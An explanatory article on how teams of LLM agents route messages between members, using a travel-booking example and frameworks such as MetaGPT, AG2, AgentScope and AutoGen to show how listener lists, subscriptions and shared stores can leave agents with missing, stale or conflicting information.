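# How Teams of LLM Agents Decide Who Receives What: Message Routing, Shared Memory and Inconsistent Context

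## What does each agent in a team know, and who decides it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a model running in a loop, with written instructions, a set of tools and its own context, which is the text the model receives. On each pass, a surrounding program sends the context to the model, which returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to search for flights or edit a file. If the model requests a tool, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer. A multi-agent system consists of several such loops working on one task. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* describes LLM instances with "separate conversation contexts, coordinated through code". Most of the difficulties of running a team arise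 because these contexts are separate.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Early attempts in the original project, which used dozens of agents, failed because the agents lost track of where the work stood. The project solved this by moving them to a platform that any agent could query for unproved pieces ready to work on.

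### What a context contains

An agent's context is the text the program gives the model in one call. Apart from what the model learned in training, this text is all the agent knows about the task. OpenAI's *Context Management*, part of the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, lists four ways to add information to the context. A developer can write it into the agent's instructions, include it in the input for the run, provide a tool that fetches it, or let the agent search files or the web. The model always receives information added in the first two ways, but it has to request information in the last two.

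In an example from the same documentation, a program stores a user's name, John, and an ID number, and gives the model a tool that returns the user's age. Every tool can read the stored record throughout the run, but the model cannot. The age enters the model's context only when the model calls the tool and the program adds the result, that John is 47, to the conversation. OpenAI uses "context" for both the program's stored data and the text the model sees, but only the text can affect what the agent does next.

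A session is the stored history of an agent's conversation, which OpenAI's *Sessions* describes as persisting across runs. Before a call, the program loads that history, and a developer can have it drop old items or remove duplicates before merging in the new ones. OpenAI explains that the result is the complete input for that turn. A message can therefore be in an agent's session but missing from its context, so finding it in the logs while debugging a team does not prove that the model received it.

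By default, each agent's context is separate, even when two agents run on the same model and the same machine. Whatever one agent has worked out exists only as text in its own context or in places where it wrote the result down. A teammate can use that work only if the program delivers it in a message or the teammate looks it up with a tool. A message is a piece of text from one agent, or from the user, that goes into another agent's context. Agents can't overhear each other or notice that a teammate looks worried, as human colleagues can.

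*LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides what a team member must understand into the overall task, its own part of the task, and information from other agents. An agent's own part normally comes with its assignment. The overall task and the information from other agents are easier to leave out, because somebody has to think of sending them.

### A travel team

For example, a team of four agents might book trips. The Planner talks with the user and divides up the work. Flights searches for flights, Hotels searches for rooms, and Budget adds up the prices and compares the total with the user's limit. A user asks the Planner for a trip to Lisbon, leaving on 12 May and returning on 16 May, for at most €1,500.

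At this point, only the Planner, one of the four agents, knows anything about Lisbon. Hotels needs the city and dates from the Planner. It also needs the landing time, because a plane that lands after midnight changes the first night of the booking, but no agent has that time until Flights finds a flight. Budget needs the spending limit from the Planner and prices from Flights and Hotels.

Partway through the search, the user writes again to change the trip dates to 19–23 May. Only the Planner's context now contains the new dates.

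### Who acts next, and who receives the result

At each step, every multi-agent system has to decide which agent acts next (speaker selection) and which agents receive a given message (routing). The component that assigns turns or work to the agents is called the orchestrator. It may be ordinary code or an agent itself, and it often passes the messages along as well.

Speaker selection and message routing are easy to confuse because many systems handle both in the same few lines of code. In the group chat of AG2, an open-source framework for agent teams, each round starts with selecting a speaker. After that agent speaks, the system routes its message by broadcasting it, which means delivering it to every agent in the team.

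In a Microsoft Agent Framework group chat, the developer can choose how the next speaker is selected, but not who receives each message. The developer can have the agents take turns in a fixed order, write a function that picks the next speaker based on the conversation so far, or let an LLM agent act as the orchestrator and choose. With any of these rules, the orchestrator broadcasts each response to all the other agents before it selects the next speaker. If the travel team ran this way, a selector could skip Hotels for ten turns and Hotels would still have the whole conversation in its session when its turn came.

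In *DyTopo* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), every worker agent acts in every round, so the program doesn't select a speaker. Instead, it decides each round who receives what. Along with its work, each agent writes one short description of what it needs and another of what it can offer. The program converts these descriptions into vectors and computes $r_{ij}$, the cosine similarity between agent $i$'s need and agent $j$'s offer, a score between −1 and 1. Agent $i$ receives agent $j$'s private message only if $r_{ij} > \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold set in advance. The program delivers messages after all the agents have finished, so each message enters its recipient's context in the next round. A software developer agent might need interface specifications in one round and test cases in the next, and its list of senders changes accordingly.

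Lu and colleagues reported an average gain of 6.2 over the strongest competing method, across coding and mathematics benchmarks and four underlying models. This is decent evidence that routing is worth deciding separately. It is weaker evidence about cases like the travel team, because the statement of a mathematics problem does not change halfway through.

*AgentVerse*, a framework from 2023, already had three separate components for setting the order in which agents act, tracking which agents each agent can see, and adding a response only to the memories of agents able to see it. Its developers had in mind agents in different rooms, where an agent in the garden should not receive a remark made in the kitchen. In their sample classroom, the agents speak in sequence and everyone receives everything, but a user can change either setting without changing the other.

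*MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams whose members each see only part of their surroundings, takes the separation furthest. Its routing module controls only whether an agent sends a message and to which teammate, while a different part of the program generates the agent's action. In one variant, the program picks the recipient at random and the model only writes the text. In another, the model first decides whether to send a message, then chooses the recipient.

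Who decides which agents receive a message varies between systems. A developer can fix the recipients in advance by attaching a list of names to an agent or a message (a listener list). The receiving agent can have a rule about which kinds of message it accepts (a subscription). The sender or an orchestrator can choose the recipients, or the system can select them by similarity score. The user probably cares most about whether Hotels gets the new dates, but usually has no direct say in it.

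### The team as a graph

Routing is easier to check in a diagram with a point for each agent and an arrow from A to B if B receives A's outputs. *COOP²* (2026), a study of cooperation among LLM agents, uses nearly the same diagram, but its arrows show who can send to whom. *MESA* (2026), a paper on the security of agent teams, calls each arrow a channel.

Suppose the travel team has six arrows: one from the Planner to each of the other three agents, one from Flights to Budget, one from Hotels to Budget, and one from Budget back to the Planner. A team of $n$ agents can have at most $n(n-1)$ arrows, which is 12 here, and broadcast uses all of them. For 1,000 agents the maximum is 999,000, so a very large team is unlikely to broadcast everything. No arrow runs from Flights to Hotels, so news of a late landing can reach Hotels only through Budget and then the Planner, and both would have to repeat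 a detail that has little to do with their own jobs.

The names of these shapes are less reliable than the arrows for showing who receives whose outputs. Microsoft describes its group chat as a star with the orchestrator in the middle, which is accurate for the connections, but the orchestrator forwards every response to everyone, so all 12 arrows are present. The "chain" in *COOP²* refers to the order of turns. Each agent waits for the previous speaker and then broadcasts to all the agents after it, so four agents have six arrows, where a literal chain would have three.

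The graph in a system's configuration specifies only which communications are possible, as *MESA* points out. The information agents send depends on the task and on choices made during the run, so even with an arrow from Flights to Hotels, Flights may never mention the landing time. Some systems also redraw the graph during a run. In *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), an agent may broadcast to every teammate taking part in the next round, send only to those it scores above the average it gives its candidates, or stay out of the exchange. The program builds the next round's arrows from these choices.

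### Private contexts and common stores

Agents can also share information without sending it to each other. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures in agent teams, repeats an earlier division of communication structures into layered, centralized, decentralized and shared message pool. In a shared message pool, agents write to and read from a common store. This store is outside every agent's context, so text in the store affects an agent only once that text enters the agent's context.

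Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a system for programming work that uses both arrangements. Each teammate is a separate session with its own context and a mailbox file that holds its messages. Teammates claim work from one shared task list. The program reports a message as sent once it has written the text to the recipient's mailbox file, which does not establish that the recipient has had the message in context, let alone acted on it. The Fermat team that Martin described likewise had 1,000 private contexts, a common database for instructions, tasks and notes, and a shared repository for the proofs.

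Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* that most real systems are mixtures of this kind, in which each agent has its own local working memory and the agents share selected material.

Agents can hold the same text without sharing a common store. In Microsoft's group chat, every agent sees the full conversation but keeps its own session, which the orchestrator updates before each turn. If the departure date appears in four contexts, a change to it has to reach all four.

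A single agent with a single context has no teammates to disagree with, and it is often a better choice than a team. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that in several business deployments, one agent that loaded extra instructions as needed frequently beat designs with many subagents (helper agents that a coordinator runs, each with its own context) on quality, and often cost less. It still recommends subagents where too much text measurably degrades a single agent's work, where tasks can run in parallel, or where one agent's instructions conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another like tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, and have trouble when they deal with each other as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

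### Inconsistent context

Agents in a team are supposed to have different contexts. The Hotels agent, for example, does not need the seat number, and leaving it out saves space for information it does need. Problems start with inconsistent context, where information that matters to the agents' work on a shared task is contradictory, missing or stale.

An agent that joins a team late can miss information entirely. In AgentScope, another framework for building agent teams, a message hub broadcasts messages among its members, but an agent receives only those sent after it joins. If a developer added Budget to a hub after the Planner had announced the €1,500 limit, Budget could add up prices but couldn't check the total against the limit unless another agent repeated it.

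Information can also go out of date after an agent receives it. Flights received 12 May as the departure date, which was correct at the time, but the user has since moved the trip to 19 May. The old date in Flights' context is now stale, meaning that it no longer matches its source, and nothing in the text marks it as old.

The remaining form is contradictory records in a common store. Suppose the itinerary in a team's shared trip file lists a departure on 19 May, while the booking notes in the same file still say 12 May. Agents that read different entries will book different trips, even though they all consulted the team's official record.

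Yu and colleagues listed similar problems with shared memory: agents overwrite each other, read stale information or rely on inconsistent versions of a fact. They also wrote that nobody had yet formally defined consistency for the memory of agent teams, or built a framework to detect violations in practice. The division here into missing, stale and conflicting information is therefore provisional, and the categories overlap. For instance, a copy usually becomes stale because an update was not delivered. One can still sort most cases by checking what the agent could have read: no value for the fact, only an old value, or two values in the store with no indication of which is correct.

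## How does a listener list decide who receives a message?

The six arrows of the travel team translate into four short listener lists, one for each speaker:

| Speaker | Agents that receive its output |
|---|---|
| Planner | Flights, Hotels, Budget |
| Flights | Budget |
| Hotels | Budget |
| Budget | Planner |

The program that runs the team repeats the same steps on every turn:

1. It picks the next speaker, using whatever rule the team has for that.
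2. It builds the speaker's context from that agent's stored history and sends it to the model, which returns an output.
3. It adds the output to the speaker's own history, so that the agent can see its earlier messages on later turns.
4. It looks up the speaker's list and appends a copy of the output, labelled with the speaker's name, to the history of each agent on it.
5. It leaves the histories of all other agents as they were.

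LazyLLM's *Multi-Agent Speaker Selection with a Director*, a tutorial that simulates a comedy news show, uses the broadcast version of this procedure. A director agent picks the next speaker, and then a two-line loop adds the message to every agent's history. To use listener lists, the loop would add the message only to the histories of agents on the speaker's list. The director could still pick speakers, but it would have to be on everyone's list to follow the conversation.

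With lists like these, the text of a message doesn't affect who receives it. If Flights begins a message with "Hotels, please note the late landing", the program will still deliver it only to Budget. Flights will then have the message in its own history, with no sign that Hotels never received it.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a looser rule, in which an arrow only permits one agent to address another. *AgentsNet* (2025), a study of how agents coordinate over a network, has each agent write a separate message to each of its neighbours. Flights could then send the price to Budget and the landing time to Hotels, and neither would have to read the other's message. But Flights would have to work out what each of them needs, which it doesn't have to do when it sends both a copy of its output.

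### Where frameworks keep the list

The travel team's lists stay fixed for the whole run. This makes them easy to check, but it also means Hotels receives either everything Flights writes or nothing. Other systems set a list for each message or change the lists while the team works, and their developers use a confusing variety of names for these arrangements.

In a beta version of AG2's networking code, every message carries its own listener list, which AG2's *Envelopes & Events* calls the audience. The function *visible_to* lets an agent see a message if the agent wrote it, if the audience field is blank, which makes the message visible to everyone, or if the agent's ID is on the list. If the field contains an empty list instead, only the sender can see the message. A bug that emptied the list would therefore hide the message from all its recipients, and this function would raise no error.

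A central hub in AG2 keeps every message in one ordered log, and each agent's view of the log leaves out messages addressed to others. ChatArena, a framework for conversations and games between language models, similarly keeps agents' messages in a common pool and filters them by receiver. Either the rules of the game or the agent sending the message sets the receiver. Before an agent's turn, the pool collects the messages visible to that agent. It can also hide messages from the current turn, which prevents a rock-paper-scissors player from seeing the opponent's move before choosing.

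The moderator in ChatArena's *conversation.py* is exempt from the filtering and reads the whole message pool. Its own messages go to everyone unless the developer restricts them.

In AgentVerse, each receiving agent has a list of the agents it can see. To find out who receives Flights' messages, you have to check every other agent's list. The program also changes these lists during a run, for instance when an agent walks from one room into another.

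When a program opens a message hub in AgentScope, the hub automatically gives each member a list of "subscribers" containing all the other members. The list belongs to the speaker, so it is a listener list despite its name. Older AgentScope code called it the agent's "audience", a word AG2 now uses for a list on a message.

A developer can control who receives a message by choosing when the hub is open. In a debate example from AgentScope, the moderator is in the hub while two debaters argue, so it receives their arguments. The program then closes the hub before asking the moderator for a verdict, so the debaters never receive it. A developer can also keep the hub open, switch off automatic delivery and send only selected messages to the members.

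In Microsoft's AutoGen framework, a sender can publish a message to a topic instead of naming recipients. Microsoft's *Topic and Subscription* gives an example with a triage agent, a coder and a reviewer. The coder and the reviewer both subscribe to a "coding" topic, so both receive whatever any agent publishes there, while the triage agent receives only messages on the "triage" topic. Microsoft calls this broadcast, but only subscribers receive the message, so nobody receives it if the topic has no subscriptions. MetaGPT, a framework that gives agents the roles of staff at a software company, also relies on subscriptions.

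An AutoGen topic also has a source, such as the address of one GitHub issue. The runtime (the program that runs the agents and carries their messages) can give each source its own copy of an agent, creating one if none exists. A travel company could use trip numbers as sources to keep the Lisbon trip separate from somebody else's trip to Rome. But a mistyped trip number would presumably start a new Hotels agent with an empty history instead of giving the developer the error message they need.

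In chat rooms based on mentions, the text of a message determines who receives it. Thenvoi's *Chat Rooms & Routing* describes rooms shared by people and agents, in which an agent receives a message only if the message includes the agent's name after an @ sign. Thenvoi says it uses this rule because irrelevant context makes agents' responses worse and wastes processing. OpenClaw's *Mention gating and history* describes a similar default for group chats on WhatsApp, Telegram and other services. But people in a Thenvoi room see every message, so a person who reads the Flights agent's remark about a late landing could easily assume that the Hotels agent has read it too.

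Some teams give their agents a messaging tool instead. In AgentScope's *Agent Team*, an agent can write to one named member or broadcast. In Anthropic's Claude Code teams, an agent writes to one teammate by name and has to send each teammate a separate message to reach them all. Mentions and messaging tools let an agent include Hotels on the one occasion when it matters, but the agent can also forget to do so.

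### What the lists save

Suppose the travel team speaks in the order Planner, Flights, Hotels, Budget for three rounds, and each message is 500 tokens long. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) On each turn, an agent reads its whole history, which consists of the messages it has received and the ones it wrote itself. Leaving out the user's request, the agents read these amounts:

| Agent | Messages read in rounds 1, 2, 3 with lists | Tokens with lists | Messages read in rounds 1, 2, 3 under broadcast | Tokens under broadcast |
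|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0, 2, 4 | 3,000 | 0, 4, 8 | 6,000 |
| Flights | 1, 3, 5 | 4,500 | 1, 5, 9 | 7,500 |
| Hotels | 1, 3, 5 | 4,500 | 2, 6, 10 | 9,000 |
| Budget | 3, 7, 11 | 10,500 | 3, 7, 11 | 10,500 |
| Whole team | 45 in all | 22,500 | 66 in all | 33,000 |

Compared with broadcast, the lists save 10,500 tokens, or about 32%. Budget saves none because it is on everyone's list, so it receives every message either way. Hotels saves the most because broadcast would also send it every message from Flights and Budget.

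The same calculation works for other teams that speak in a fixed order. Let $n$ be the number of agents, $a$ the number of arrows and $R$ the number of rounds. Let $f$ be the number of arrows that point to an agent speaking later in the same round. The number of messages read is then

$$\frac{R(R-1)}{2}(n+a) + Rf.$$

The first term counts messages from earlier rounds, including each agent's own, and the second counts messages from earlier in the current round. For the travel team, $n=4$, $a=6$ and $f=5$, which gives $3 \times 10 + 3 \times 5 = 45$. Broadcast has $a=12$ and $f=6$, which gives 66.

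In a long run the first term dominates, so the amount the team reads approaches 10/16 of what it would read under broadcast. These particular lists can never reduce reading by more than 37.5%. In both arrangements, the amount read grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, so a team that runs for hundreds of rounds will also need to shorten its histories.

### What a missing listener costs

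In round 2, Flights switches to a cheaper flight that arrives on 20 May instead of 19 May. Hotels acts next, but it isn't on Flights' listener list, so it doesn't receive the message about the change. It books a room from 19 May, and the user pays for an unused night.

The new arrival day can still reach Hotels through Budget and the Planner, but not before round 3. If each of these two agents independently passes it on with probability 0.9, Hotels learns it by round 3 with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and misses it in about one case in five. If Flights changes the arrival day in round 3, the run ends before Hotels can learn of it.

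The 0.9 is only an illustration, and it may be too high for a detail that a summary of costs would probably leave out. If each of the two agents kept the detail with probability 0.7, it would get through less than half the time.

Adding Hotels to Flights' list fixes the problem. Hotels then reads one extra message in round 1, two in round 2 and three in round 3, which adds 3,000 tokens. The team's total rises to 25,500 tokens, still 7,500 fewer than with broadcast. The extra tokens seem well worth it for a trip that costs up to €1,500.

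Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, measured the value of an additional path. In more than 29,000 runs over 100 tasks, they deliberately dropped, delayed or altered messages between agents. In one team, a worker passed its evidence to a verifier, which passed it on to a deciding agent. Another team used the same chain, but the worker could also message the deciding agent directly. In a third, a supervisor assigned the task and received the evidence back.

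The team with the direct arrow succeeded in 53.0% of the disturbed runs, compared with 3.3% for the plain chain and 3.2% for the team with a supervisor. When the lost message contained the worker's evidence, the direct arrow raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points over either alternative. It made a difference of less than 0.7 points when the fault came before the worker produced its evidence, because both paths then depended on the same missing information. Switching to a different model made at most 4.5% of failed runs succeed, while switching to the team with the direct arrow did so for between 19.3% and 27.0%.

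Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design. The direct arrow always carried the evidence as it stood before the fault, and some tasks counted as failures if the expected evidence had not arrived, even when the answer was right. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a second path protects a fact than of how often real teams fail without one.

Zhou and colleagues also recorded whether each failure was silent, meaning that it gave no immediate signal. In the runs with complete records, losing the worker's evidence altogether never caused a silent failure, because the next agent was due a message that didn't come. When a message arrived with part of its content missing, 76.2% of the resulting failures were silent. The travel team's problem is probably closer to partly missing content, because Hotels isn't expecting a message from Flights and so has no reason to stop and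 ask.

### Testing a list before a run

A developer can find gaps like this one without calling a model. For each fact, the developer writes down which agent learns it first, which agents need it and when. The developer then goes through the turns in order, keeping a set of agents that could know the fact. At first the set contains only the agent that learns it. Whenever an agent in the set speaks, its listeners join the set. If an agent has to act on the fact before joining the set, the lists fail the test.

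For the travel team, the results look like this:

| Fact | Learned first by | Needed by | Earliest arrival | Agents that must repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and dates | Planner | Flights, Hotels, Budget | Same round, before each acts | None |
| Flight price | Flights | Budget | Same round, before Budget acts | None |
| Total is over the limit | Budget | Flights, Hotels | Next round, before either acts | Planner |
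| No rooms on these dates | Hotels | Flights | Next round, before Flights acts | Budget, Planner |
| New arrival day | Flights | Hotels | Next round, after Hotels has already acted | Budget, Planner |

Only the last row fails on timing. In the row above it, the news arrives in time, but only if two agents repeat something outside their own jobs. A direct arrow from Hotels to Flights wouldn't deliver the news any sooner, because Flights speaks before Hotels in every round, but it would remove two points where the news could be lost. That makes the arrow worth adding if the fact is important.

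The result also depends on when agents act. If Hotels acted before Flights, a direct arrow between them would still deliver the new arrival day a round late. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes teams whose agents each act on receiving a message, teams whose agents all act at once in rounds, and teams whose agents act independently without a common clock. If all agents act at once, a message takes a full round to cross each arrow, so Hotels shouldn't book anything in round 1. Without a common clock, the test can show that a path exists but not that the message will arrive in time, so the developer would have to make Hotels wait until it has the flight details.

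An agent can also get information through a tool. If Hotels looked up the current flight booking before reserving a room, it would not need a message from Flights. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of recovery in tasks on a website's administration pages, where agents read tables in a loop. They examined 110 runs of one model in which a result from the website had failed to arrive. In 82 of these runs, the agents later received another table, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without another table failed.

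Two paths give little protection if the same fault can affect both. In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues corrupted evidence in teams that checked what they received and requested it again if it looked wrong. When the corruption affected both the original message and the replacement, the chain failed in all 18 runs, while the team with the direct arrow succeeded in all 18. When the corruption also reached the direct arrow, that team failed every time too. Similarly, if Flights' message reached Hotels through both Budget and the Planner, but the Planner got its version from Budget, a mistake by Budget would affect both copies.

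Passing the test means only that a fact could reach the recipient. The speaker still has to include it in a message, and the program has to put that message into the recipient's context. AgentScope's *Release Notes* (2026) describe a fault, fixed in August, that left team messages unread until the user's next turn. If a message arrived just as the recipient's run was ending, after its last inbox check, the sending side detected a run still in progress and didn't wake the agent again. This could happen even when both agents were on all the right lists. Thenvoi tracks each message separately for every recipient, as delivered, being processed, processed or failed, which would make such a delay easier to spot.

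### Who keeps the list, and what a new agent receives

The developer has to keep fixed lists up to date. Suppose the travel team gets a fifth agent, Insurance, which needs the dates from the Planner and has to report a price to Budget. Adding it creates eight more possible arrows. The developer will probably remember to write Insurance's own list, having just written the agent, but could more easily forget to add Insurance to the Planner's list. Insurance would then never receive the dates.

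Subscriptions reduce this risk because the new agent's own subscription determines what it receives, and the Planner's settings stay the same. Budget still needs a subscription that covers insurance prices. In AutoGen, the application can add or remove subscriptions while the team is running.

An AgentScope hub rebuilds all its members' lists whenever an agent joins or leaves. When an agent leaves, the hub takes it off the others' lists but does not clear the agent's own list. If the program called that agent again, its replies would apparently still go to its former teammates, even though it would no longer receive theirs.

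Some systems let agents change the membership. In AgentScope's newer agent teams, only the leader can add or remove members. Thenvoi allows any agent in a room to bring in another if the two are already contacts. Claude Code automatically updates its file of team members as teammates join and leave, and any teammate can read the file to find out whom it can write to. The more freely agents can add others, the less a developer can test in advance, because some of the arrows don't exist until the run has started. The program could repeat the path test each time the membership changes, which takes very little computation, but someone would also have to write down which facts the new agent requires.

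New agents also lack the team's history, as Budget would if it joined an AgentScope hub late. A new Claude Code teammate receives the project's standing instructions and a first message from the lead, but not the lead's conversation. A stored log can supply the missing history. AG2's visibility function doesn't check when an agent joined, so by that rule a newcomer could read every earlier broadcast, including the one with the €1,500 limit. Without such a log, an existing agent has to write the newcomer a summary. A summary for Insurance has to give the trip's dates as 19–23 May and leave out the original dates, although the Planner's history contains both.

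## How do MetaGPT and other role-based frameworks share information?

Role-based frameworks give each agent a job, such as "Architect", and use it to decide what the agent does and reads. An early example, *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), sets up GPT-4 agents as a small software company. A user types a request for a program, and five agents turn it into a specification, a design, a task list, code and tests. The agents publish these documents to a shared message pool, and each agent subscribes to the kinds of document it needs.

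### The software company

The five agents are the Product Manager, Architect, Project Manager, Engineer and QA (quality assurance) Engineer. Each has a written profile, a goal and constraints. The Product Manager also has a tool for searching the web, and the Engineer has one for running code.

Hong and colleagues took the order of work from standard operating procedures, the written routines that human companies use to divide up a job and set standards for what each stage hands over. MetaGPT turns such a routine into a sequence of prompts, with a required format for each agent's output:

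| Role | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Product Manager | The user's request | Product requirement document (PRD), with goals, user stories, rival products and a list of requirements |
| Architect | PRD | System design, with files, data structures, interfaces and a diagram of calls between them |
| Project Manager | System design | Task list, with a task for each code file |
| Engineer | PRD, system design, task list | Code |
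| QA Engineer | Code | Unit tests, which check small parts of the program |

The documents replace conversation between agents. Hong and colleagues compare free chat to the telephone game, in which a message changes a little with each retelling. They also wanted to prevent small talk, such as agents asking each other whether they have had lunch. Fixed headings make missing sections easier to notice and help the next agent find what it needs.

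The Engineer also writes and runs unit tests for its code. If they fail, it compares the code with the PRD, the design and its earlier messages before trying again, up to three times.

### One requirement from start to finish

Hong and colleagues illustrate the process with a request for a Python program that lets the user draw an image. The Product Manager reads the request and writes the PRD. But the PRD in their paper describes a different program, a colour meter that shows the red, green and blue values of any point on the screen. The PRD's user stories and the rival products it lists are all about picking colours.

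The Architect reads the PRD and designs the colour meter as four files. It writes under a heading for anything unclear that the requirement is clear. The Project Manager reads the design and makes each file a task. The Engineer then writes *color_picker.py*, which opens a colour chooser and stores the user's choice. The QA Engineer reads this code and writes a test to check that the stored colour starts as black, the default in the Engineer's code.

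The finished program in the paper is a drawing app, so Hong and colleagues probably printed some documents from another run by mistake. But if a Product Manager did make this error, the later agents would have trouble catching it. Agents that read the PRD normally learn what the user wants from a section that restates the original request. Here that section is wrong, and an Architect that sees only the PRD has nothing to compare it with. The QA Engineer's test would also pass, because it checks the code against the code's existing behavior.

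MetaGPT's source code suggests that some agents see even less than the paper describes. The file *schema.py* (alexanderwu, 2023) defines bundles of documents for particular jobs. The bundle for writing a code file has fields for the design, the tasks, the existing code and a plan of changes, but none for the PRD. The bundle for testing has fields only for the code and the test. The bundle for changing an existing project does include the requirement and the PRD's filename. Adding the user's original request to the testing bundle would use few tokens and give the QA Engineer something independent to test against.

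### How the code routes a message

In each MetaGPT message, the *cause_by* field records the action that produced the message, *sent_from* records the sender, and *send_to* lists the addressees. DeepWisdom, the company behind MetaGPT, explains in *Agent Communication* that the sender only has to state where a message came from, and the receiver subscribes to values of *cause_by*. A role subscribes by passing a set of actions to a function called *_watch* in its set-up code.

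A message then goes through these steps:

1. An agent finishes an action, and the program wraps the output in a message with that action in *cause_by*.
2. The environment, a program object that holds all the agents, checks the *send_to* field against each agent's addresses.
3. It puts the message in the buffer (a waiting list) of every agent that matches.
4. Each agent looks through its buffer for messages caused by an action it watches. If it finds one, it chooses an action of its own, runs it and publishes the result.

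MetaGPT has both a listener list and subscriptions. *send_to* defaults to everyone, so the listener list normally lets every message through and only the subscriptions filter them. In the code that two Chinese-language tutorials quote, *MetaGPT day06 Environment组件源码 多智能体辩论* and *【AI Agent系列】【MetaGPT多智能体学习】5. 多智能体案例拆解*, the environment checks addressees and pushes messages into buffers, and each agent then applies its own subscriptions. DeepWisdom instead describes the environment as delivering messages according to subscriptions.

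The *send_to* field is useful when two agents perform the same kind of action, because *cause_by* doesn't distinguish their messages. In the second of these tutorials, two agents debate, and each addresses its speeches to its opponent by name. This also keeps each speech out of the speaker's own buffer, where it could trigger another turn.

MetaGPT's default values can cause odd errors. If a developer leaves *cause_by* blank, *schema.py* fills in the user's requirement as the cause, so in a travel team built on MetaGPT, an unlabelled flight price could reach the Planner as a new request from the user. If a developer creates a message with an empty *send_to*, it goes to everyone, which would leak a message meant to be private. In AG2, an empty audience hides the message from everyone but its sender, so a message meant for the whole team would not reach the other agents.

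MetaGPT logs a warning when a message has no recipients. But a message addressed to everyone counts as having recipients even if no agent watches for it, so a missing subscription won't trigger the warning.

Wrong labels can also stop a team. DeepWisdom's documentation gives an example with four agents. A splits a job into ten subtasks, B does them, C compiles the results, and D reviews them and sends feedback to B. B watches the actions of A and D, C watches B's action, and D watches C's. If a developer set up C by copying B's code and forgot to change the action, C's output would carry B's label, and D would wait for a label that never appears.

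#### Waiting for every input

Hong and colleagues write that an agent acts only after receiving everything it depends on. The *_watch* function alone doesn't guarantee this. According to another tutorial, *2024.5组队学习*, a single message from a watched action is enough to start an agent. DeepWisdom's sample relies on agents being able to start on one message, since B has to begin work when it receives either a subtask from A or feedback from D.

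The difference rarely matters in the software company, where each document builds on the one before it. It would matter for the travel team's Budget agent, which needs prices from both Flights and Hotels. If Budget just watched both agents' actions, it would start when the flight price arrived and might report that the trip was under €1,500 without counting the hotel. The developer has to add a check that both prices are present and, if either can change, that they belong to the same version of the trip.

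An agent that waits for every input can stall if one never arrives. DeepWisdom's sample treats the environment as idle when no agent has new messages to process. A team would therefore count as idle even if its Budget agent were still waiting for a hotel price, so a developer should check for the expected final document rather than assume that an idle team has finished.

### Listener lists compared with subscriptions

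The travel team's six arrows could equally well be subscriptions. Flights and Hotels would subscribe to the Planner's messages, Budget to those of the other three agents, and the Planner to Budget's. The routes would be exactly the same, including the missing one from Flights to Hotels. What changes is who has to maintain them, and which mistakes are likely:

| | Listener list held by the sender | Subscription held by the receiver |
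|---|---|---|
| Who must know whom | The sender's list names each receiver | The receiver names a kind of message, and the sender needs no names |
| Adding an agent | Edit the list of every agent it needs to hear from | Edit the subscriptions of every agent that needs to hear from it |
| Likely omission | A sender's list leaves out an agent that needs the message | A receiver doesn't subscribe, or the message has the wrong label |
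| Old messages for a late joiner | Available only if the system keeps a log | Available only if the pool keeps messages and the newcomer reads back through them |
| Auditing routes | Easy to see who receives an agent's output | Easy to see what an agent receives |

Subscriptions make it easier to add an agent only when it reads from more agents than it supplies. To add Insurance, the developer has to edit one existing agent either way, the Planner with listener lists or Budget with subscriptions. Subscriptions need fewer changes for an agent that reads many other agents' work and reports to one of them, while listener lists need fewer for an agent that reads little but supplies everyone, such as one that looks up public holidays.

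Broad labels can make even these edits unnecessary. If Budget subscribed to anything labelled as a price, it would receive Insurance's messages without any edits. MetaGPT's labels are names of actions, so this works in MetaGPT only if several agents share a general action such as "quote a price". With broad labels, agents also receive more irrelevant messages, including prices for options the team has already rejected.

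The stronger argument for subscriptions is probably that whoever writes the receiving agent decides what information it gets. The developer of the Hotels agent has to think about what a hotel booking requires, so they are more likely to remember the arrival day than the developer of the Flights agent. This advantage disappears if one person writes both agents at the same time.

Hong and colleagues describe a message pool from which any MetaGPT agent can directly retrieve what it needs. But the environment code quoted in the tutorials copies each message to the agents present at the time and adds it to a history marked as for debugging, so an agent that joined later would start with an empty buffer. MetaGPT's code also refers to file stores for product requirements documents, designs and task lists, which a new agent could read if its developer programmed it to.

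A developer can audit the labels with a short program that collects every label the agents produce and every label they watch. Any label that appears in only one set is worth checking. If a developer had copied B's action into C in the four-agent sample, this check would catch the mistake before the first model call, because D would be watching an action that no agent performs. The check wouldn't detect that Hotels lacks a subscription to flight results if Budget already watches them, so the developer still needs the path test for individual facts.

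Even an accurate list of subscriptions may include events that the model never reads. In AG2's beta version, code can subscribe to alerts on a stream of events, and the alerts stay in the history. But by default AG2 leaves them out of the text it sends to the model, so a developer who wants the agent to react has to write code that turns alerts into messages.

An agent that subscribes to several kinds of message may also receive them out of order. Apache RocketMQ, a message-queue system with a feature for agent teams, keeps messages in order within a single topic. If Hotels subscribed to one topic for the user's dates and another for flight results, a flight result based on the old dates could arrive after the new dates. Hotels therefore shouldn't assume that the last message to arrive reflects the latest state of the trip.

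### Paired dialogues and delegated tasks

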